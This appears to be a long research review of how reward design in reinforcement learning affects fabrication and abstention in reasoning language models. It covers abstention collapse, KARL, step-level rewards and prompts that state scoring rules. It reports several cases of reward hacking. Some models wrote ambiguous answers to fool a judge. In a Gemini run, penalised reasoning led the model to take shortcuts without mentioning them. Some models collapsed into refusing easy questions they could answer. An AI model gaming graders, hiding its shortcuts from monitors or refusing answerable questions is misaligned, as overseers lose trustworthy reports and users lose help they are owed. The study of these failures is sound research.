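Removing the division restores the intended threshold but doesn't prevent collapse. Discarding the groups in which every response abstains and generating new ones doesn't prevent it either. Each training step then has a larger effect but requires proportionally more generated responses, so the model drifts toward abstention at the same rate per response.

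### Collapse in a language model

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with a threshold of 82%. They used a method without GRPO's division, so normalization could not cause a collapse. The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

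The researchers tracked 500 easy questions outside the training set. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

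A control run for each of the three removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. In these controls, the median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check, so the losses on hard questions caused the models to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient, which measures how strongly the reward changes the model, was 0 on a fixed set of test questions, compared with 108 in the control. The KL penalty's gradient was also nearly 0 in the collapsed runs.

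These runs show that the mechanism can operate in a real language model, but not how often it does in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to meet their conditions, and the model had to decide whether to answer before writing anything else. A reasoning model usually writes a trace first and can refuse in many ways, a case their experiments don't cover.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, although this model tended less to answer everything. Given the option to refuse, it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering the easy questions fell to near zero by step 10 and stayed around 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still refused a substantial share of the easy questions.

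The theory predicts such a late recovery. While the model rarely answers, a growing share of its few answers are to easy questions. Eventually the average answer earns a positive score, and training starts to make the model more likely to answer. Most training runs would end long before that. One pass through the 19,200 questions that Gao and colleagues used, in batches of 64, takes only 300 steps.

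### Training confidence and abstaining later

To keep models from abstaining on every question, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, which is scored with a proper scoring rule. After training, when people use the model, a program replaces any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold with "I don't know".

This keeps the push from fading. With a Brier score, the push on a reported confidence q is 2(p − q), where p is the chance that the answer is right. If the model reports zero confidence in an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, the push back up is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The model also keeps answering, so the checker keeps showing which answers are right. The guarantee is weaker when the model writes its confidence as text, because choosing among tokens brings back a factor that can shrink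 to zero. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm in practice, since language models usually start out overconfident.

The reward also needs a correctness term, because a Brier score alone rewards deliberate failure. Che and colleagues give α points for a right answer and add 1 minus the Brier score. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

1 + (α − 1)p + p².

If the chance of being right, p, rises from 0 to 10%, a calibrated model's expected reward rises from 1 to 1.01 when α = 1 and to 1.11 when α = 2. Setting α = 1 gives RLCR's reward plus a constant. Improvement raises this reward, but the slope is zero at p = 0, so a model that always fails and reports zero confidence gets no push to improve. Any α above 1 makes the slope positive there. Damani and colleagues trained with α = 1 without such a failure, so the extra weight on correctness is better seen as a precaution than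 as something every run needs.

The researchers trained the same two models this way with α = 2. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of easy questions that cleared the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% of the easy questions above the threshold, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. In these runs, a small add-on read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a confidence the model writes out would work as well.

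The remedy also gives up on teaching the model to abstain. Anyone who uses the model without the cutoff gets all its guesses.

### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues found the same failure in ordinary GRPO training and call it the "abstention trap". With the ternary reward and a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct quickly reached 100% abstention on NQ. Every group then had equal rewards, so learning stopped. With larger batches the model kept answering, but its accuracy still dropped early in training.

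The researchers trace this behavior to the mix of responses in each group. They sampled eight responses to each question and excluded groups that provide no training signal about abstaining. Among the rest, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65, no matter how small its extra reward over a wrong answer is. Abstentions increase so early in training because the model gets most questions wrong at that stage.

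*UCPO* (2026), a formal analysis of fixed credits for expressing uncertainty, reaches a similar conclusion about weak models but finds the opposite problem in strong ones. When most responses in a group are right, an abstention scores below the group's average, so training makes abstaining less likely even where it was reasonable. As a remedy, *UCPO* removes the fixed credit from the calculation of an abstention's advantage.

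Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether any of the eight responses is right. If at least one is, an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer still earns −1. For the first half of training, KARL also applies binary grading to half of the questions, so that the model learns to answer more before the pressure to abstain reaches full strength. The table compares KARL with the plain ternary reward. Each cell in the middle columns gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the last column gives the share of KARL's additional answers that were right.

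| Model and test | Ternary | KARL | Right among additional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 | 60% |
| Llama, BioASQ | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 77% |
| Qwen, NQ | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 | 43% |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 | 55% |

KARL recovers many right answers, most clearly for Llama on BioASQ. For Qwen on NQ, more than half of the additional answers were false, so a user who thinks a false answer does as much harm as a right answer does good would prefer the plain ternary reward there. KARL withholds the credit for abstaining if even one answer in the group is right, as does the similar variant that Wei and colleagues tried. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt gets at least one right answer in eight attempts 83% of the time.

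Two of Gao and colleagues' variations show that a model can also go to the other extreme and almost never abstain. When they used only binary grading in the first half of training, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second half couldn't reverse this because none of the sampled responses abstained. The model ended with 44.5% false answers on NQ. When they trained on questions that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and gave 51% false answers. A training set needs enough hard questions to teach abstention, but with too many, the plain ternary reward can make the model stop answering.

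### Why TruthRL kept answering

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues used the same two models and the same ternary reward, but the models kept answering in the main runs. Che and colleagues give two reasons. First, the penalty was 1, so the intended threshold was already 50% and GRPO's normalization could not move it. Second, the training questions came with documents, so answering probably earned more reward than abstaining from the start.

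The published figures support the second reason. For each model, the table compares how often its answers were right before training with how often it abstained afterward. If the first percentage is below the threshold, answering initially scores lower on average than abstaining.

| Experiment | Right among answered, before training | Answer threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
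| Jha and colleagues, Granite | 48% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite | 48% | 50% | 78% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 71% | 50% | 16% |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 71% | 65% | 41% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama on NQ | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen on NQ | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama on CRAG | 53% | 50% | 24% |
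| Wei and colleagues, Qwen on CRAG | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama on CRAG | 53% | 75% | 34% |

Every model that ended up abstaining on more than half of the questions had started below the threshold. The last row shows that starting below it doesn't always lead to collapse. This agrees with Che and colleagues, who present the condition as necessary but not sufficient. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from test questions rather than training questions, and the experiments differ in other ways.

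The 53% in the Llama rows leaves little margin, and a side experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that this margin can easily disappear. They replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a rule-based checker. The resulting model gave false answers to only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but its accuracy was about zero, so it abstained on roughly 96%.

Wei and colleagues attribute this to the poorer training signal from the rule-based checker, which is plausible given Llama's results before training. It answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. If a checker marks correct answers as wrong in just 2.7% of all responses, for instance because they are worded differently, answering loses points on average. Che and colleagues audited 3,600 answers graded by their own program and found errors of this kind in 5% to 13% of responses to hard questions.

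A better judge doesn't guarantee success. Gao and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter judge as Wei and colleagues and still saw a complete collapse. Such a judge can also err in the opposite direction. When Gao and colleagues let it decide whether a response was right, wrong or an abstention, the model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as right if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore used fixed rules to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and had the judge grade only the other responses.

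### Collapsed runs as evidence

A collapsed model gives almost no false answers, but this does little to support the guessing explanation over the trace-habit explanation, because abstaining removes false answers whatever their cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B also stopped giving answers that were right at least 94% of the time, which counts against the training method more than against the guessing explanation.

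The control runs nevertheless show that grading strongly affects whether a model answers. The model answered either nearly all of the easy questions or nearly none, depending on whether the reward applied to the hard ones.

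## Does changing the reasoning, with the credit for abstaining left alone, also change fabrication?

The experiments so far changed the reward for a model's final answer. Testing the trace-habit explanation requires changing the reward for its reasoning while keeping the credit for answers and abstentions the same. Several groups have tried something like this. Most improved the answers a little, but few kept the credit for answers fully fixed, and most did not count false answers separately from abstentions.

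### Do false statements in a trace lead to false answers?

Chemistry makes this question easier to study, because a program can check a claim such as "this molecule contains a carboxylic acid" against the molecule's structure. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked such claims in the traces of four reasoning models. They counted a chemical group as fabricated only if it was absent from the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. When a model called Chem-R had to write out a molecule's structure from a description, about 35% of its traces contained at least one fabricated group. Fabrications preceded 31% of its right answers and about 37% of its wrong ones, so they are of little use in predicting whether an answer is right.

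To see whether such claims affect the answer, Li and colleagues edited traces that had led to right answers and had the model answer again. When they replaced the chemical groups named in the trace with wrong ones, 7% of the answers became wrong. Replacing the names with synonyms, which should make no difference, flipped 2.3%. Using the whole trace from a different molecule changed about 30%. For 669 answers, they could compare the same kind of error in the trace and in the question. It flipped 5% of the answers when it was in the trace and 41% when it was in the question. Chem-R evidently relies far more on the question than on its own statements about it.

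Some parts of the trace affect the answer more than others. Chem-R often drafts pieces of the molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. In traces with such drafts, a wrong draft flipped 11.4% of the answers, while wrong group names flipped 5.7%.

Answers can also depend little on the reasoning trace outside chemistry. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer. They cut each trace short at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the trace after training than before. On tasks where the trained model's answer depended little on the trace, a copy trained to answer without one did about as well.

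These results do not refute the trace-habit explanation, which is about later answers to other questions, not the answer that directly follows a false claim. The habit can form only if right answers follow false claims fairly often, because otherwise grading the answer would be enough to discourage the false claims. The chemistry results show that this can happen, but not that the habit spreads to other questions.

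Nie and colleagues looked for effects on other questions. They took cases in which a small model misread a news article in its trace but still answered correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the misread points. The articles did not support 59% of the answers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave, or 49% of those from Qwen3-1.7B. These figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the question, out of five for each case, that the model failed most often. A model that misreads a passage is also likely to misread it again when asked about it directly, whether or not training reinforced the mistake.

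Tracking models during training better shows whether false claims spread. Li and colleagues found that the share of fabricated claims fell from 34.7% in the Llama model underlying Chem-R to 22.1% after supervised training on chemistry. The share was 22.6% after reinforcement learning that graded only the answer, so this grading did not reduce fabrication in the traces, but it barely increased it.

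As Nie and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with answer-only GRPO, its traces on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, more often contained statements that the article did not support, while its answers became better supported. If the habit of making unsupported statements carried over from traces to answers, we would expect the answers to get worse too. The reward for right answers may have outweighed such an effect, but there is no sign of one in this run.

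### Wrong answers to questions the model can get right

Some false answers are hard to explain as guesses because the model can produce the right answer. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models answer the same TriviaQA questions with and without a reasoning trace. The middle columns of the table show percentages of all questions. The last column shows how many of the questions the model answered correctly without a trace were no longer answered correctly when it reasoned first.

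| Model | Wrong directly, right with a trace | Right directly, wrong with a trace | Right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

Reasoning helped overall at every model size, but it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. For example, one model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia when it responded directly, but with a reasoning trace it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

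The table overstates the problem somewhat. The judge counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some of the lost answers may be abstentions. Some answers also change by chance, since a model that samples its answers can give a different one on a second try even without a reasoning trace.

A later step of the study helps rule out chance as the whole explanation. To choose training questions for the 4B model, Wang and colleagues sampled six answers with a trace and six without for each of 76,523 questions. They kept 5,660 questions with a large gap in either direction. If the trace made no difference, chance would produce at most about 260 such questions. The trace therefore affects the answers to many questions, although the total doesn't separate those it helps from those it harms.

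Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, found similar errors within mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 2,500 problems, and a much larger model located the mistake in each wrong solution. If the mistake was a false statement of fact, the larger model turned it into a separate question for the smaller model. In about two thirds of the wrong solutions, the smaller model had made a factual error but answered the separate question correctly. In only about 11% of the wrong solutions, it made a factual error and also answered the separate question incorrectly. A second judge produced similar figures, 59% and 12%.

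The model might get a fact right the second time by luck, or because the rewritten question is easier. But Hu and colleagues also showed directly that surrounding text can mislead these models. When they added irrelevant conditions that left the solutions to school mathematics problems unchanged, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for one model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for its reasoning version.

The incentive to guess doesn't fully explain either finding. It explains why a model that doesn't know an answer offers one anyway, but here the model could produce the right answer, which earns more reward. The incentive can't explain how the model lost that answer. It may still explain why the model didn't abstain once its reasoning had left it uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning traces for lost answers often contain remarks such as "Hmm, not sure".

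The findings don't clearly support the trace-habit explanation either. When a false step leads to a wrong answer, GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including that step. False steps go unpenalized only when the answer is right, and both findings concern wrong answers. A tendency to be distracted by earlier text could explain both findings, even if the reward has no fault.

### Rewarding individual steps

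Nie and colleagues directly penalized unsupported statements in the reasoning trace. They trained three small models to answer questions from documents. A right answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned −1, as in the answer-only GRPO runs they used for comparison. If the answer was right, a checking model also scored each sentence of the trace, giving +1 if the document supported it and −1 if not, with deductions for repetition. These scores applied only to the trace sentences, so an unsupported sentence did not reduce the credit for the answer.

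In the method's second component, when the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to the point just before it and writes a new continuation. Training can then compare two responses that are identical up to that point.

The table also includes Li and Ng's factuality-aware step-wise optimization (FSPO), an earlier method that scores the steps and averages the scores over the trace. Each cell shows the percentage of answers the document did not support, then the F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. The figures are averages over five datasets.

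| Model | Untrained | Answer-only GRPO | FSPO | Step rewards and new continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.8 / 44.9 | 22.7 / 38.7 | 30.5 / 54.2 | 20.2 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.7 / 60.2 | 20.0 / 63.7 | 18.3 / 61.5 | 16.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.9 / 69.3 | 18.2 / 69.9 | 9.8 / 69.5 | 8.5 / 73.7 |

Qwen3-1.7B gave fewer than half as many unsupported answers when trained with the step rewards as it did after answer-only training, although the credit for answers was the same in both. The trace-habit explanation predicts such a drop. For the other two models, the drop was only 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

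But an unsupported answer isn't necessarily false. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, answer-only training lowered the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that the judge considered supported, from 93% to 80%, but raised the F1 score from 73 to 77. So some of the unsupported answers must have matched the reference well. The model may have taken them from memory rather than from the document, which is a fault in a reading task but isn't fabrication.

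The 1.5B model also did badly with the step rewards but without the new continuations. Its answers were unsupported 32.8% of the time, ten points more than with answer-only GRPO, though its F1 score was much higher (54.3 against 38.7). Penalizing false sentences therefore reduced unsupported answers only when combined with the new continuations.

FSPO separates the trace from the answer less cleanly. It pools the step scores into a single score for the trace, so a true statement can offset a false one. That score also affects how strongly training reinforces the answer, so a fall in false answers would fit both explanations. In the Qwen models, FSPO avoided the rise in unsupported answers that answer-only training caused. In the 1.5B model, the rate of unsupported answers was about eight points higher with FSPO than with answer-only training.

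Hu and colleagues kept the credit for answers fixed and made a much gentler change to the trace. The model compares each step of a response with the other responses in its GRPO group, giving more weight to those with correct answers, and judges whether they support or contradict the step. Steps that the other responses support then get a slightly larger share of the reinforcement, and steps they contradict get a slightly smaller share. The method needs no outside source of facts because it targets errors on facts that the model usually gets right.

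The adjustment is small. When the answer is right, a step whose consistency is one standard deviation below the trace's average still gets 95% of the usual reinforcement, and no step gets less than 80%. Training therefore still makes a false step in such a response more likely, though less strongly than it otherwise would. Hu and colleagues also ran FSPO on the same data. Each cell below gives accuracy on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, in that order.

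| Model | Answer-only GRPO | FSPO | Step consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 / 19.6 / 9.7 | 54.3 / 18.7 / 10.9 | 52.4 / 21.2 / 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.8 / 54.5 / 17.8 | 73.4 / 49.1 / 18.7 | 71.1 / 55.3 / 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.8 / 40.3 / 23.8 | 68.9 / 41.1 / 25.2 | 71.4 / 42.8 / 24.3 |

The step-consistency method beat answer-only GRPO in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. FSPO beat it in six of the nine, by about half a point on average over all nine. The consistent gains suggest that changing how reasoning steps are reinforced can improve answers even when the grade for the answer stays the same. But the gains are small, and these scores don't distinguish a false answer from an abstention. When the researchers quadrupled the strength of the adjustment, accuracy on mathematics fell.

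After training with this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made an error about a known fact on 16.9% of mathematics problems, down from 22.8% before training. Answer-only GRPO might have achieved part or all of the same reduction.

Li and colleagues cleaned up traces far more thoroughly, but they also changed the credit for answers. They continued training Chem-R with a reward that credits a right answer only if the trace contains no fabricated claim, and that also rewards verified claims. A lucky guess with invented support therefore earns no credit for accuracy. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, while task performance stayed about the same. This is a single training run, but it agrees with the editing experiment, since cutting the share of fabricated claims by about four fifths had little effect on the answers.

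### Making reasoning compete with direct answers

Wang and colleagues tried to stop reasoning traces from spoiling right answers without grading their content. In ordinary GRPO for a reasoning model, every response in a group contains a trace, so training compares reasoning only with other reasoning. They instead had the model write six responses with a trace and two without, and graded all eight the same way. A right answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

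Suppose both direct answers to a question are right, but only two of the six reasoned answers are. If the group contained only the six reasoned answers, each wrong one would have an advantage of −0.67 and each right one +1.33, before division by the standard deviation. In the mixed group of eight, the average reward is 0, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Including the direct answers therefore makes training discourage the wrong reasoning more and reinforce the right reasoning less. If reasoned answers do better than direct ones, including the direct answers has the opposite effect.

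The researchers compared this method with reinforcement learning on reasoned responses alone, using the same questions and the same reward for answers. On six tests of factual knowledge, average accuracy rose from 23.3% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.9% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on mathematics did not fall. The reasoning traces did not get consistently shorter, so the method did more than teach the models to reason less.

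"I don't know" earned −1 throughout, so credit for abstaining can't explain this gain. Something in training besides the incentive to guess also affects factual errors. But the gain depended on training with questions for which the trace made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the same number of randomly selected questions, it was about as accurate as before training.

The evaluation also grouped abstentions with wrong answers, so the measured gain is in right answers. Qwen3-4B still gave no right answer to about three quarters of the questions. For most of these, the model probably lacked the fact in both modes, and better reasoning can't supply it. Whether the model then guesses or abstains depends on something this experiment did not change.

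### Shorter reasoning

A long trace gives a model more opportunities to make false statements, so shortening it might help. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using questions that lack the information needed to answer them. They found that reasoning models often write within roughly the first quarter of the trace that something is missing, but keep reasoning and may answer anyway. For example, if a problem doesn't say how many students are on a campus, the model may assume a typical number and calculate with it. This fits the guessing explanation well, since the model has already written that it lacks the information.

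Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, with three different rewards. All three gave credit for correct answers to answerable questions and for abstaining on unanswerable ones. The first reward did nothing else. The second also subtracted a small amount for each token beyond a set length. The third, which they call SURE, also penalized reasoning that continued after the first mention of missing information. The table shows how often the trained models abstained on mathematics problems with a missing value.

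| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and length penalty | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 72% | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 73% | 87% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70% | 69% | 63% |
| Average of the four | 71% | 73% | 69% |
| Average trace on unanswerable questions, in tokens | 1,170 | 243 | 591 |

The improvement described in the paper's title is relative to the models before training, and the accuracy-only reward also produced it. The length penalty made the reasoning traces about four fifths shorter than the accuracy-only reward did, but the average abstention rate barely changed. Results were similar on AbstentionBench, which covers more kinds of unanswerable questions. Excluding subjective questions and false premises, the 4B models abstained on 69% of its unanswerable questions before training, 85% after accuracy-only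 training and 77% after training with SURE. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the credit for abstaining, and shortening the reasoning added nothing consistent.

SURE did have an advantage on answerable questions. In the same part of AbstentionBench, its accuracy was 72%, the same as before training, compared with 69% for the accuracy-only reward and 64% for the length penalty.

SURE and the accuracy-only reward nominally give the same credit for abstaining, but SURE's efficiency penalty can lower the reward for abstaining. Suppose a trace of 20 sentences first mentions the missing information in the fifth, and the model then abstains. The response earns 1 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If the trace never mentions the gap, no penalty applies, so a response that invents the missing value earns 0.5. Without the penalty, abstaining would earn 1, so the penalty shrinks its advantage over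 fabricating from 0.5 points to 0.125. This may explain why SURE sometimes did worse than the accuracy-only reward.

### Adding a reasoning reward to credit for abstaining

Wei and colleagues tested whether rewarding the reasoning trace adds anything when abstaining already earns more than a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with the ternary reward and combined it with a score for reasoning quality in three ways. The first version multiplied the answer reward by 1 plus the reasoning score. The second added a multiple of the score to the answer reward. The third multiplied the answer reward by the score only when the answer was right.

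| Reward | False answers | Right answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward alone | 19.4% | 56.6% | 56.6 |
| Multiplied by 1 plus the score | 19.4% | 56.4% | 54.7 |
| Score added | 19.1% | 55.2% | 59.1 |
| Right answers multiplied by the score | 19.3% | 54.9% | 55.1 |

None of the versions reduced false answers by more than 0.3 points. In the same setting, replacing the binary reward with the ternary one had removed about half of the false answers. These particular additions are not worth the effort for a developer who already uses the ternary reward.

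The comparison is a weak test of the trace-habit explanation because the extra rewards hardly changed the reasoning they were supposed to improve. The reasoning score rose by 2.5 points in one version and fell in the other two. If false statements in the traces stayed about as common as before, then under this explanation the answers should not change either.

The choice of score may be part of the reason. Before training, right answers had an average reasoning score of 92%, false answers 12% and abstentions 0%. The score follows the outcome so closely that it mostly repeats information the answer reward already provides. It also measures the overall quality of the reasoning, so it doesn't single out false statements in traces that lead to right answers. According to the trace-habit explanation, those statements are the cause of fabrication.

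The formulas also change the credit for answers. In the last version, a right answer with a reasoning score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a wrong answer still scores -1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, compared with one half under the plain ternary reward. In the first version, a wrong answer is penalized more when its trace is scored well than when it is scored poorly, because the multiplier enlarges penalties as well as rewards. This creates an incentive for bad reasoning when the answer is likely to be wrong.

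A better test would keep binary grading for the answer, regardless of what the trace says, and add a separate penalty for false statements in the trace. It would then count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately. Nie and colleagues came close to this design, but they measured whether documents supported the answers and did not report abstentions.

### How grading a trace can backfire

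Penalizing a model's written reasoning can change what it writes without changing what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

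The accident concerned shortcuts rather than false statements of fact. Removing a false claim about a molecule improves a trace, whereas removing an admission that the model took a shortcut or guessed hides useful information. But a grader may not be able to tell false claims from admissions. A checker that penalizes unsupported statements may lower the score of a trace containing "I'll assume the answer is 1962", but it would not penalize the same guess made silently. Such training could make traces look more factual without reducing the number of guesses in the answers.

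The experiments in this section show milder forms of the same problem. Nie and colleagues found that models rewarded for supported sentences began to write true sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning, so the researchers had to add a penalty for redundancy. In the chemistry study, the share of Chem-R's traces that contained the complete answer rose from 14% to 22% after training against fabricated claims. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may be taking a shortcut by committing to a structure early and then making claims that fit it. The checker accepts any chemical group that appears in the model's own answer, so those claims would count as supported even if the answer is wrong.

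## Do frontier models guess less when told how they are scored?

Nearly all the training experiments so far have used small open models. Outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models with a different reward, but they can change the prompt. If a model guesses only because it treats every question as part of a test scored on accuracy alone, it should guess less when the prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers.

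### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its prompt states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. With a "closed rubric", the model sees only the question. Their Nature article compares the two on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using four leading models of late 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They ran all four at default settings, without equalizing cost, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the models.

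The open-rubric prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is greater than the abstention credit. When reporting results, the researchers converted the scores to equivalent penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, so that a model that always abstains scores 0.

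In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows results per hundred questions. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

| Model | Right, rule not stated | Right, prompt says to always guess | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
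| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Stating the 50% threshold raised every model's net score, most of all Grok 4's. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded strongly to being told to always guess. With no stated rule, it abstained on about a third of the questions, and when told to guess, it got nine more questions per hundred right. If it then answered nearly everything, it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, since only about a quarter of the extra answers were right, compared with 55% of those it gave with no stated rule.

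At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would not score below zero on average, because it would give only answers that were worth the risk. At the 75% threshold, where the penalty is 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 72% of its answers even when the prompt stated no rule, so it needed to drop only a few more of its worst guesses to reach 75%, but it did not reach it.

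The 90% threshold is a harsher test, partly because a penalty of 9 magnifies grading mistakes. If the grader marks one in twenty right answers wrong, a model that is right 94% of the time appears to be right 89% of the time and loses points on average. Such mistakes are less likely to explain lost points at the 75% threshold.

These results fit both explanations of fabrication. Under the guessing explanation, accuracy grading has left the models with a strong tendency to answer. A prompt can counteract this tendency, so abstentions rise with the stakes, but much of it remains because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Under the trace-habit explanation, the models absorbed false statements during training and now give them with high confidence. A high threshold makes the models withhold low-confidence answers, but they still give these false ones.

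A model that follows a scoring rule can withhold answers on request, but this doesn't explain why it answered so readily before. Researchers could investigate the cause by giving the same prompts to copies of one model trained with different rewards. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

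### A check that costs accuracy

Kalai and colleagues used the same experiment to ask why developers might not adopt a method that reduces false answers. Their example is a consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. The check works because a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but when it makes up a date, it often produces a different one the second time.

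The table shows what the check did when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Each cell gives the approximate percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

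For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. Most users would welcome that trade, but on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, GPT-5 would drop from 49 to 42. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out.

With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every threshold. At a stated threshold of 50%, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5. These gains come from the penalty rather than from telling the models about it, because the check also raised net scores under closed rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 points either way, and every other model gained more under closed rubrics than under open ones.

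Stating the rule matters most when errors carry no penalty. The prompt then says to always guess, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. A closed rubric can't trigger this switch, because it gives the model no information about whether abstaining lowers its score. The experiment therefore shows that a model with an adjustable check can do well under any stated rule, but it doesn't show that withholding answers ever improves plain accuracy.

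### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues also reran SimpleQA on OpenAI's o4-mini and its successor GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI's earlier figures list as gpt-5-thinking-mini. They tested each model with the question alone and with a prompt stating that only right answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
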